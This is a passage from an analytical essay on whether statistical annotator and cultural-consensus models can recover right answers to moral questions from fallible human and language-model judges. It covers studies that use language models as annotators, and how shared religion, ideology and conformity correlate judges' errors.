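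Passing the test doesn't help us choose between the two solutions, because the products are the same in both. It also doesn't show that each judge's reliability is constant across questions. If half the questions were about promises and half about abortion, and four judges all had reliabilities of 0.9 on promises and 0.3 on abortion, each pair would agree on 70% of the questions, so the three products would be equal. To detect the variation, we would have to look at how often all four judges agree, which would be on 45.2% of questions rather than the 44.5% that a constant reliability of 0.82 implies. We would need nearly 20,000 questions for that gap to reach twice its typical sampling error.

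Most importantly, Jaffe and colleagues point out that the products also match if three or all four of the judges rely on the same hidden source. Suppose Jane, Eric and Amir take their views from the same sermons, and the 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that looked like their reliabilities are really how often each of them follows the sermons. Suppose also that the sermons are right 70% of the time and that Rosa, who has never heard them, is right 90% of the time. The panel passes the test exactly, but the model recovers what the sermons teach instead of the truth. The formula gives Jane a reliability of 0.9 and Rosa 0.66, when the true values are the other way round, so the model rates the best judge on the panel as the worst.

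## What have these models found in real moral judgments?

Researchers have applied annotator models such as Dawid–Skene to several large collections of moral data. Most of these studies asked annotators which moral value a text expresses, not whether anything was wrong. An annotator could label the sentence "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" as "authority" even if they think deference to elders does more harm than good. Asking whether it is wrong to ignore one's elders would require them to give their own moral view.

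The hidden answer for a label is also a different kind of fact from the hidden answer for a verdict. The first is a fact about a text and a classification scheme, much like whether an X-ray shows decay, while the second is the moral truth, if there is one. A historian of propaganda might label appeals to purity very reliably and still have terrible moral judgment, so reliability estimated from labels can't be assumed to hold for verdicts. Some studies that seem to ask whether an act is wrong instead ask how other people would judge it, and in those the hidden answer is a fact about public opinion.

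### Which value does a text express?

The largest application of an annotator model to moral data is *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025). It used three collections of text that annotators had labelled for five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These values come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people's moral thinking is about.

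| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text (average) | Agreement index for the five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 33,686 | 23 | 3.8 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Reddit | 17,885 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| News | 54,867 | 654 | 1.3 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

The agreement index is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 0.52 means that two annotators agreed on 76% of texts, and 0.33 means they agreed on about 67%. Even the higher values are less impressive than they look, because two annotators who each marked a random tenth of the texts would agree on 82% of them, for an index of 0.64. On whether a text expressed any moral value, the index was only 0.34 for Twitter and 0.38 for Reddit.

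Skorski and Landowska tested how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do the same task. They fitted a version of the Dawid–Skene model to each value separately, with the language model as an extra annotator. To choose between the two mirror-image solutions, they assumed that annotators are right more often than not, using a prior equivalent to only five imaginary cases per annotator at 80% accuracy. This assumption is easy to defend for people reading short English texts.

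The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 and 2025. On average, they missed 19.4% of the values that were present, while human annotators missed 52.7%. The models wrongly marked absent values 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people. They typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators, although the ranking for the Reddit collection is coarse because it had only six annotators. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly worse than the average Reddit annotator on fairness.

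This result depends heavily on how the "true" label is decided. Some earlier work counted a value as present if at least one annotator had marked it, and by that rule the same two researchers had found that language models missed more than expected. Other work used a majority vote. To see how the inferred labels differ, we can take the average human error rates above and suppose that a fifth of texts express a given value and that four people have read each text.

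| People who marked the value | "At least one" rule | Majority | Inferred probability that it is present | The same, if a language model also marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | absent | absent | 3% | 13% |
| 1 of 4 | present | absent | 19% | 54% |
| 2 of 4 | present | tie | 65% | 90% |
| 3 of 4 | present | present | 94% | 99% |

Two marks out of four count for more than two silences, because these annotators often overlook a value but seldom invent one.

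The last column points to a problem with the scoring. When one person in four has marked a value, the language model's own mark moves the inferred answer from "probably absent" to "probably present", and the model is then scored as correct. It is unclear how much this raised the published scores. The effect was probably largest for the news collection, where most texts have a single human label and all three models ranked above at least 97% of annotators on care.

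The 53% miss rate may also reflect a stricter standard for marking a value. The Twitter annotators' guidelines warned them against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent", so people may have needed stronger evidence than the models did. In the annotator model, a stricter standard shows up as a higher error rate. However, Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert sided with the models in most cases. This is useful evidence that people missed values, but it comes from one expert and from posts chosen because the models had marked more.

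An earlier approach was to discard disagreements without estimating each annotator's reliability. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) removed either the texts on which annotators disagreed most or the individual labels that didn't match those given to similar texts, then trained a classifier on the rest. Removing mismatched labels improved the classifier on all three of their text collections, while removing disputed texts clearly helped only on Twitter. However, they split the data into training and test sets after the removal, so the test also became easier. Removing disputed texts can also delete real differences of opinion. One of their examples is a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers, which annotators labelled differently depending on whether they supported the police.

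The work of Yi Ren, a researcher at the University of Adelaide, moved from one view of disagreement to the other within a year or so. In the 2025 conference abstract *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, Ren objected that majority voting treats annotators as equally reliable and independent. Ren proposed a neural network that estimates each annotator's confusion matrix "with respect to the hidden ground truth". The abstract gives no results.

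In the later paper, *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did not model a hidden truth but tried to predict whether each of the 23 Twitter annotators would say that a tweet upholds a value, that it violates the value, or that the value is absent. They started from BERT, an older language model that many researchers adapt for classification, and added a layer with settings for each annotator. They measured success by the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for perfect prediction.

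| Version | Average F1 score on individual annotators' labels |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for every annotator | 62.6 |
| Each annotator leans towards or away from each label | 66.8 |
| Each annotator has a separate way of reading the text | 72.8 |

The gains were largest for authority, loyalty and purity (another name for sanctity), the values annotators agreed on least. But the most detailed version was substantially worse than the simplest one at predicting each tweet's combined label. Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a learnable pattern, not noise, and that good scores on combined labels can hide it.

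The differences between annotators seem to be systematic, but a systematic difference can still be an error. A dentist who always overlooks small cavities is predictable, and a Dawid–Skene model would describe that error with a confusion matrix, much as Ren and colleagues describe an annotator's leaning. So we can't tell from its predictability whether a leaning is a mistake or a legitimate perspective. Part of what their model learned was simple, since its predictions were about as good when the researchers replaced the learned leanings with each person's overall frequency of using each label.

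Ren and colleagues give another reason to abandon a single scale of reliability. Their annotators fall into groups that labelled few or no tweets in common, so the data can't place all 23 annotators on one scale. Skorski and Landowska's language models labelled every tweet, which connects the groups, but mainly by comparing each group with the models.

Some labels both describe and evaluate. For *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people mark which of 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. One person marked 379 comments and another 1,575. All ten agreed that 5.2% of the comments were racist and that 23.8% were not. The model sorted the annotators into two groups with different standards of severity, rather than inferring one answer. The two groups' scores for the comments had a correlation of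 0.60. The groups differed most over political commentary, where calling a remark racist is partly a moral judgment.

### Is the act wrong?

Studies that ask people for actual verdicts have made much less use of annotator models. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, collected about 32,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The stories came with some 625,000 votes from readers. In a separate task, paid workers compared 10,000 pairs of acts and chose the less ethical one, such as putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs or telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library. (All five workers thought the library remark was worse.)

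Lourie and colleagues used an annotator model, MACE, only to decide which workers could take part. MACE scores people by how well they agree with one another, which is a sensible way to exclude those who click at random. But someone with unusual moral views can also get a low score, so the workers who passed may have been more alike than people in the population they came from.

The researchers then estimated the F1 score of an ideal predictor that knows exactly how opinion divides on each question. This ceiling was 0.846 on the paired acts but only 0.707 on the stories, because many stories split the readers. They also asked 1,000 more workers about 20 of the pairs and tried to explain the answers with a few underlying traits per person. Much of the variation remained unexplained, so one or two dispositions, such as strictness, apparently don't account for the workers' differences.

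*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* describes Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later trained on 1.7 million crowd judgments, mostly from educated white workers in the United States. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It matched the workers' labels on new examples 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

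That 92.8% measures agreement with the workers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such a system inherits the prejudices its crowd shares, and they published the judgments without endorsing them as correct. They trace their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 looking for the principles behind many people's judgments. Rawls later held that principles must sometimes also overrule judgments, but Delphi's training includes only the judgments.

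### A panel made of language models

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying a Dawid–Skene model to verdicts on acts, with language models as the judges. It used 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Each model scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 to 1 on justice, virtue, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (which judges them by total benefit) and common sense. The main panel was GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 13B, all well behind current systems.

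The hidden answer for each dilemma and heading is "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Instead of a confusion matrix, each judge has a typical score and a spread for each hidden answer. GPT-4o mini, for example, averaged 0.66 for acceptable acts and 0.42 for the others, with spreads of about 0.13 and 0.14, so a score of 0.7 from it is about eight times as probable if the act is acceptable. The EM algorithm starts with typical scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and this determines which hidden answer is labelled "acceptable".

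The model uses one set of numbers for each judge across all five headings. This is questionable because Llama 2's F1 score against the panel's combined answer was 75 on justice but 38 on deontology.

To test the method, the researchers added a fake judge that scored every act 0 or 1 at random. In a plain average, such a judge can decide the verdict. If the four real models give 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, their average is 0.475, just under the cutoff of 0.5. A random 1 raises the average to 0.58, above the cutoff, while a random 0 lowers it to 0.38.

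| F1 score against the combined answer | Justice | Virtue | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging: random judge | 81 | 72 | 81 | 79 | 75 |
| Averaging: best real model | 75 | 67 | 58 | 62 | 59 |
| EM: random judge | 56 | 47 | 50 | 47 | 42 |
| EM: best real model | 89 | 83 | 79 | 78 | 82 |

Under averaging, the random judge agreed with the panel's answer better than any real model did. The EM method learned that its scores were unrelated to the hidden answer and gave them almost no weight, and the other models' results barely changed. (Even so, it scored higher than Llama 2 on deontology and utilitarianism, partly because Llama 2 often gave neutral scores that counted as "not acceptable".)

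This is a good reason to prefer EM to averaging, but a random judge is about the easiest kind of bad judge to detect, because its errors match nobody else's. Adding two fake judges that shared a mistaken principle would have made the test harder and more relevant to morality.

Yuan and colleagues also brought Llama 2 closer to the panel by retraining its internal representation of words such as "deontology", which raised its F1 score on deontology from 38 to 59. They take such an improvement as a sign that the panel's answer contains coherent moral knowledge. The improvement suggests that the answer follows a pattern a model can learn, but a model could also learn a consistent prejudice. And once a judge has been trained to agree with the others, its agreement is no longer separate evidence.

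In a small comparison with people, they recruited participants online to rate 400 of the dilemmas on a six-point scale for deontology and utilitarianism. The panel's verdict matched the human one in 56% of cases for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, compared with 50% for coin flips. When people chose either end of the scale, agreement rose to 68% and 78%. The researchers also published ten example cases, each judged by ten Asian and ten European participants. In two, both groups rated the narrator's behaviour acceptable under both theories, while the language models rated it unacceptable under both. One narrator had traded away his nephews' Xbox after repeated warnings, and the other had asked to pay only for his own meal when his date said she saw him as a friend.

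It is hard to say what, if anything, the panel got wrong in those cases, because it wasn't quite asked for a moral verdict. The instructions told each language model that it represented "a wide range of people's thoughts" and asked how likely the public was to see the behaviour as moral. So the hidden answer is closer to a forecast of public opinion. Yuan and colleagues say that such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and that their own aim is coherence, not correctness.

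### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Whether several language models count as several judges depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Skorski and Landowska report how often two models make the same mistake, but both papers give reasons to expect shared mistakes.

In Yuan and colleagues' study, all the models judged Reddit stories from short summaries that GPT-4o mini had written. If a summary left out that the nephews had dropped out of school, every judge would miss that fact. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, and on most headings it agreed with the combined answer more than the others did.

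Skorski and Landowska's three models come from three companies, but on Twitter all three marked care in tweets that didn't express it far more often than people did. Claude did so 36% of the time, DeepSeek 29% and Llama 28%, against 7% for the average annotator. These figures alone don't show whether the models went wrong on the same tweets, which greatly affects how strong their agreement is as evidence. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly mark care in only about 3% of tweets that didn't express it, and three marks together would favour "care is present" by 22 to 1. If they misread the same tweets, all three could be wrong on as many as 28%, and three marks would favour it by only about 3 to 1, hardly better than one model alone.

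The risk is probably greater for verdicts on acts. Developers train their models on overlapping text, often with similar guidance about which answers are acceptable, so a moral view common in that material could reach every model. The formula for the effective number of judges applies to models as well as people. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5 (a made-up figure), five models would be equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, and no number of models could be equivalent to more than two.

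Researchers usually measure shared mistakes by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer, which requires knowing which answers are wrong. Without an answer key, the best available check is to compare how often each pair of judges agrees, using four or more judges. Yuan and colleagues had enough data for this check, with five models and over 42,000 dilemmas, but they don't report doing it. The check would still miss an influence shared by all the models.

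### The check that is missing

In the studies of sentence pairs and DNA mutations, researchers could compare at least some of the recovered answers with reference answers. None of the moral studies has done this for judgments of whether an act is right or wrong. Delphi's accuracy is how often it agrees with the workers' labels on examples held out of its training, and Yuan and colleagues compared their panel with 400 human ratings. Skorski and Landowska's expert checked what a text expressed, not whether anything in it was wrong.

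These models can fit moral data, give less weight to a judge who answers at random, and predict what particular people will say. But we don't yet have a case of someone recovering a moral answer from fallible judges and then confirming it against a standard other than people's or models' opinions.

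## Is there one hidden answer, or one for each community?

When Jane, Eric and Amir took their views from the same sermons, the annotator model recovered what the sermons teach, not the moral truth. An anthropologist studying the congregation would count that as a success. *Cultural consensus theory*, which Romney and colleagues presented in 1986, uses nearly the same mathematics as the annotator models, but its hidden answers are the ones a community holds. The anthropologist uses a questionnaire to estimate both the answers and which informants know them best.

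In this theory each informant has a *cultural competence*, D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Informants who don't know it guess. With two possible answers, half the guesses are right, so

reliability = D + (1 − D)/2

and therefore D = 2 × reliability − 1. This is the quantity *a* from the three-judge formula. The main equation is also the same: each pair's agreement rate, after a correction for guessing, equals the product of the two competences. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable answers. "Competence" here means agreement with a group's view, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, defines it in just that way.

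Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions with known answers. The competences they estimated without the answer key had a correlation of 0.93 with those they calculated from it, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. The exception was a statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. Most of the students believed it, so the method returned "true", which correctly reported their belief even though it was wrong about the film.

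The same goes for moral questions. Romney and colleagues cite a study that measured how closely people's views on disciplining children matched the consensus, and used this to predict corporal punishment in their families. The consensus in such a study is a norm about hitting children, and the method doesn't test whether hitting them is wrong.

### Testing for a single key

The theory assumes that all informants share the same answer key. If they do, differences in competence should explain who agrees with whom. Romney and colleagues check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that account for the pattern of agreement. They accept the assumption if every informant has a positive value on the first factor and that factor accounts for several times as much variation as the second.

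In one of their examples, informants in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicine.

| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variation due to the first factor | 69% | 23% |
| Variation due to the second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Informants with a negative value on the first factor | 0 | 11 |

The answers about contagion easily pass this test. Average competence was 0.82, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.91, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. When people share an answer key and their average competence is 0.7, nine informants are enough to classify 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

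The answers about hot and cold medicine fail the test. To see whether the town contained two cultures, the researchers reanalysed the 12 informants with positive values, but this group had no dominant factor either (24% against 22%). They concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs on the subject. A panel that fails the test may therefore have several answer keys or none.

A common rule of thumb is that the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports this ratio for three sets of answers about state capitals. The ratio was below 3 in two of them, even though questions about state capitals have only one answer key. The consensus model still performed well on data that did not meet the rule.

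The rule can also miss a second answer key. Suppose a large panel contains two camps of equal size with equally reliable members, and the camps' keys agree on a share *s* of the questions. With enough questions, the ratio of the first factor to the second is *s*/(1 − *s*). At *s* = 0.75 the ratio is exactly 3 and everyone's value on the first factor is positive, so the rule could treat the panel as one culture even though its camps hold opposite views on a quarter of the questions. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose a different test that doesn't depend on the ratio.

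### Models with several keys

Later models assign each informant to one of several cultures and estimate a separate answer key for each culture. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) does this for answers on a continuous scale, and *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does it for answers in ordered categories, such as "fine", "bad" and "very bad".

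The 2014 model treats a rating as the result of two steps:

impression = the culture's value for the item + error

rating = stretch × impression + shift

The calculation uses log-odds, so ratings stay within the scale. The typical size of the error is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. The stretch and shift describe how the person uses the scale. If Eric gives lower numbers than Jane but ranks the acts in the same order, the model can put them in the same culture.

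Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, extended this model so that researchers don't have to fix the number of cultures beforehand. The extended model also predicts a culture's view of new items from numerical descriptions of them. They fitted it to 40 sets of ratings, covering jokes, the healthiness of foods, risks, leaders and first impressions of faces. The best fit for every set had more than one culture. The average number of cultures was 4.82, and in 23 sets one culture included at least half the raters.

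These counts make the differences look larger than they are, because a culture with a single member counts as much as one with thousands. The model found two cultures among lay people rating foods, but the spread that Gürkan and Suchow report implies that more than four-fifths of the raters belonged to one of them. For jokes it found 12 cultures, but it explained 27% of the variation in ratings of new jokes, the same as a version with one culture. Across all 40 sets, allowing several cultures raised this figure modestly, from 33% to 41%.

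None of the 40 sets contains moral judgments. Gürkan and Suchow chose subjects where, in their view, consensus helps to make something true, and left out purely objective and purely subjective ones. If agreement makes a joke funny, two groups with different tastes can both be right about it. With eating meat, part of the dispute is whether agreement can make it right or wrong.

### Two truths, or one camp that is nearly always wrong?

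Suppose a town has two camps whose teachings give opposite answers to every question on a long list. Each person gives their own camp's answer 90% of the time, independently of everyone else. We can describe the town in two ways:

- **One key.** The first camp's teaching is the truth. Its members have a reliability of 0.9, and the second camp's members have a reliability of 0.1.
- **Two keys.** Each camp has its own right answers, and everyone has a reliability of 0.9.

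Jane and Rosa belong to the first camp, Eric and Amir to the second. Take an act that the first camp's teaching condemns.

| Verdict | Probability with one key | Probability with two keys |
|---|---|---|
| Jane says "wrong" | 0.9 (she is right) | 0.9 (she is right by her key) |
| Eric says "wrong" | 0.1 (he is right) | 0.1 (he is mistaken by his key) |
| Jane and Rosa say "wrong", Eric and Amir "not wrong" | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 |

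Every other pattern of verdicts has the same probability under both descriptions, so more questions or more judges wouldn't help us choose between them. Label switching gives a third description, in which the second camp is right and the first is nearly always wrong.

In practice, the choice between one key and two depends on the modeller's rules about reliability. Romney and colleagues don't allow anyone to do worse than guessing, so in their theory these two camps can't share a key. A modeller who allows reliabilities below 1/2 can keep a single key, and would do so if they generally prefer simpler models, since the second key doesn't improve the fit. Neither the limit on reliability nor the preference for simpler models is evidence about right and wrong.

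The tie breaks if the camps agree on some questions and disagree on others, and each camp has at least two members on the panel. Suppose their teachings agree on 60% of the questions. Two members of the same camp still agree on 82% of the questions, and members of different camps agree on 56.4%. If the first camp's teaching is the truth, Eric and Amir are each right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). With independent errors and constant reliability, they would agree on only about 51% of the questions, not 82%.

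The test with four judges shows that no other single key would work either. On the rescaled measure, agreement is 0.64 within a camp and 0.128 between camps. The product for the two same-camp pairs is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, while the product for two mixed pairs is 0.128 × 0.128, or about 0.016. With a single key, constant reliabilities and independent errors, the two products would be equal. When the camps disagree about everything, the measure between camps is −0.64, so both products are about 0.41 and the test can't detect the split.

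But the tie returns if a judge's reliability can vary from one question to another. The first camp's teaching could be right on every question, with Eric and Amir right 90% of the time on the shared questions and 10% of the time on the disputed ones. Or the second camp could be right on some disputed questions and the first on others. With ten disputed questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible single keys, even if we assume the camps are right wherever they agree. All of them predict the same verdicts as the two-key account.

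So partial overlap rules out a single truth only if each judge is equally reliable on every question, which is doubtful when the questions range from promises to abortion. Researchers can still use the verdicts to identify the two camps, their members and the questions that divide them. They can then ask each camp which factual beliefs it relies on. If the camps disagree only about eating fish, and one believes that fish feel no pain, evidence about whether they do may settle part of the dispute.

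### A separate truth for each voter

If each community can have its own right answers, each person might too. *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth* (List and Spiekermann, 2016) proves a jury theorem on that assumption. The theorem generalizes a thesis of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which *What Should the Voter Know* explains. In an election with two candidates, a voter has "core knowledge" if they know which candidate would produce better results from their own point of view. If every voter has core knowledge, the majority gets the result it prefers.

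Voters can often be mistaken without spoiling this result. Suppose candidate A would be better for 55% of voters and candidate B for the other 45%, and that each voter has a 70% chance of recognising which is better for them. The expected vote for A is

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52

In a large electorate A is almost certain to win, although three voters in ten vote against their own interests.

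However, it isn't enough for everyone to beat chance. If the 55% who would do better under A recognise this 60% of the time, and the 45% who would do better under B recognise it 80% of the time, A's expected share of the vote is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.42, and B wins. Schamberger notes that the theorem therefore needs the two groups to be about equally good at recognising what suits them.

This theorem still has an overall right answer, but it depends on the individual truths and so on who the voters are. If enough of A's natural supporters moved away, B would become the correct choice. In Condorcet's theorem, the right answer doesn't depend on who is in the group. It makes sense for the answer to depend on the group in choices such as a swimming pool's opening hours. If we applied the theorem to whether a parent may read a child's diary, reading it could be wrong by Jane's standard and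 not by Eric's, and we could learn from a large vote which verdict more people would reach if they applied their own standards correctly. A family choosing a rule might want to know that, but if Jane and Eric each think the other is mistaken, it doesn't settle what they are arguing about.

### Correct by local standards

Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who defend democracy with Condorcet's theorem, think that the theorem can apply to politics even without the moral facts that realists believe in. Schamberger discusses two standards they offer instead:

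- On the *conventionalist* standard, a decision is correct if the community's prevailing norms recommend it.
- On the *majoritarian* standard, a decision is correct if it is correct from the point of view of the larger part of the community, within limits that prevent tyranny.

Conventionalism is close to cultural consensus theory, with one answer key per community, and the majoritarian standard is close to a theorem with one truth per voter. Conventionalism needs a fairly broad consensus, so a question that splits a town 60–40 may have no conventionally correct answer, but it still has a correct answer under the majoritarian standard.

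Schamberger, who has a separate argument against realists, accepts that legislators could easily be competent by either standard, because they can learn what people think from polls and advisers. But he objects that many of them aren't trying to report what people think when they vote. Some vote for what they believe is the common good, some follow their conscience and some follow their party. Suppose a legislator knows that local norms condemn euthanasia but votes for it out of conscience. Treating the vote as a sincere report of the norm would make the legislator look incompetent, when in fact the legislator knew the norm and wasn't reporting it. Schamberger concludes that we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere, as the theorem requires.

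The damage this does depends on how often the other motives lead to the same vote. On a yes-or-no question such coincidences can hardly be rare, although Schamberger thinks they probably are. Suppose 40% of legislators try to follow the norm and succeed 80% of the time, while the other 60% vote on other grounds and match the norm half the time. The average vote then matches the norm with probability 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62. The average would fall below 1/2 only if the second group voted against the norm more than 70% of the time, which is unlikely if their consciences were formed in the same community. Party loyalty is a more serious problem, because 200 legislators who follow one leader supply little more than one judgment about the norm.

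Researchers who run a panel can avoid most of this by asking everyone the same explicit question, either whether it is wrong to read a teenager's diary or whether people here think it is wrong. The second question is much easier to study, because researchers can check the panel's answer against a good survey of local attitudes.

Judging an answer by local standards also limits how far anyone can criticise it. Schamberger points out that if a community's norms condemn same-sex marriage, a conventionalist must call a ban there correct, and so must a majoritarian if most people there oppose same-sex marriage. Critics could still object that the ban rests on a misreading of the norms, or that the norms have since changed, but not that the community's view is mistaken.

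## What if religion, ideology or conformity leads most judges into the same error?

When Jane, Eric and Amir learned their views from the same sermons, Rosa was still judging for herself. The case is harder if the whole panel has heard them. Suppose every judge's verdicts come from one ideology, which has an answer to every moral question. Each judge gives the ideology's answer with some probability *r*, independently of the others. Whatever answer the ideology gives, it is right with probability *q*. For any one question, the probability of the verdicts is then

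sum over the ideology's possible answers of P(that answer) × product over judges of P(the judge's verdict, given that answer)

The truth doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does *q*. A larger panel or a longer list of questions would tell us more about what the ideology teaches and how closely each judge follows it, but an analyst who started with an opinion about *q* would finish with the same opinion. As with the sermons, an annotator model would report *r* as the judge's reliability. The true reliability is

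*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

because a judge is right by following the ideology when it is right or by departing from it when it is mistaken.

| Share of questions the ideology gets right (*q*) | True reliability of a judge the model rates at 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.74 |
| 60% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.34 |

The verdicts look the same in every row. Two judges rated at 0.9 agree on 82% of questions whether the ideology is always right or right 30% of the time.

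Assuming that the judges beat chance doesn't solve this problem, although it did when label switching left only two solutions. Anyone who follows the ideology more often than not beats chance whenever *q* is above 1/2, so the assumption rules out only the lower half of the range. The panel's answers could still be right 51% of the time or always. The competence-sensitive theorem predicts this kind of ceiling on the accuracy of large groups, but here we can't determine from the verdicts how high it is.

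The result is exact only if the judges respond to nothing except the ideology. Suppose they have a little insight of their own, and follow the ideology 90% of the time when it is right but 80% of the time when it is mistaken. In a panel of a thousand, about 900 judges will back the ideology's answer on questions it gets right, and about 800 on questions it gets wrong. We could then sort the questions by level of support, and the share with higher support would be *q*. But this works only if the difference in support comes from the truth of the answers, and some teachings might instead be less popular because they are inconvenient.

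### Religion

A church teaches many moral verdicts at once. Catholic doctrine condemns abortion, euthanasia, contraception and in vitro fertilisation, so Catholics can agree about all four without having reasoned about any of them separately. In the United States, Pew Research Center polls have long found that most white evangelical Protestants want abortion to be illegal in most or all cases, while a large majority of people with no religion want the opposite. (These polls ask about the law, which is not quite the same as asking what is wrong.)

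Affiliation is an imperfect measure of religious influence, though. Many Catholics reject their church's teaching on contraception, so a model would need a different *r* for each topic. People also choose or leave churches partly because of their moral views, so the correlation between affiliation and verdicts overstates the teaching's effect on those verdicts.

Comparing believers with outsiders can show whether a particular teaching lies behind a verdict, but only if the outsiders haven't absorbed it too. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, questioned 120 people in Poland, of whom 87 were Catholic and 29 were atheists. None of the participants who answered alone thought it acceptable to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, those participants almost certainly included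 atheists, which suggests that Catholic belief isn't the whole explanation. But Polish atheists usually grow up among Catholics and may have absorbed their teaching. The comparison also can't detect the influence of a disposition that all humans inherited, a possibility that matters most for beliefs found everywhere.

### Ideology

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. If the advisers all rely on the same theory about how risky certain financial products are, they are still likely to be right or wrong together. A shared moral or political ideology can have the same effect on judges.

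The way political opinions cluster is evidence that ideology leads many judges into the same error. Views on abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and climate policy have little logical connection, yet someone who knows a partisan's view on one can often guess the others. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi has argued that this should reduce partisans' confidence. A person who accepts a party's whole package must think that their own side is right on all these questions and the other side is wrong on all of them. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that, because someone who guessed on eight unrelated yes-or-no questions would get all eight wrong only once in 256 attempts on average. Partisans on each side therefore have to explain why their opponents are reliably mistaken.

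The best reply is that the questions are more closely related than they look. One premise, perhaps about how much equality matters, could support all eight verdicts, and if the premise is correct, the verdicts may be too. But whether the verdicts come from a sound premise or from loyalty to a party, they then depend on a single judgment, and a model that treats them as separate tests of someone's reliability counts one test eight times.

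### Conformity

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people said which of several lines matched another in length after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that, on average, about 32% of answers conformed, and that textbooks tend to neglect the other 68%.

Moral versions of the experiment usually find an effect too. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2013 study of 33 students that found strong conformity on moral dilemmas, and another from the same year in which people conformed less on moral norms than on social norms and standards of decency. In an experiment that Paruzel-Czachura and her colleagues ran over Zoom, four actors gave the less popular answer to eight dilemmas before the real participant spoke, while a control group answered alone. The last column below gives an estimate of how often people copied the actors,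 assuming that the rest answered as they would have alone.

| Question | Actors' answer | Gave that answer alone | Gave it after the actors | Implied rate of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May you break a terrorist's son's arm to stop a bomb? | no | 22% | 38% | 21% |
| May you stop a waiter from serving a murderous president a dish that would kill him? | yes | 60% | 68% | 20% |
| May you end one patient's life-saving dialysis to spare two others from nausea? | yes | 5% | 23% | 19% |
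| May you kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others? | yes | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Answers moved towards the actors' on all eight dilemmas, but only four of the changes were statistically significant. The tests were one-sided, and the result for the terrorist's son would not survive a correction for running eight tests. Fedorov and Steshova (2025) repeated the design with 104 young Russians and 15 situations and also found significant conformity, whichever side the actors took.

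Over the eight Polish dilemmas, the implied rate of copying ranges from 14% to 21% and averages between 17% and 18%. In the earlier opinion-leader example, judges who were right 60% of the time on their own lost nearly all the benefit of numbers once they copied the leader more than one time in six. For judges who were right 70% of the time, the threshold was two times in seven. So conformity of this strength would remove nearly all the benefit of a large panel if its judges barely beat chance, but would do much less harm if they were better. The comparison is rough, since each condition had only about 60 people and the pressure came from four strangers on a screen rather than a preacher or a parent.

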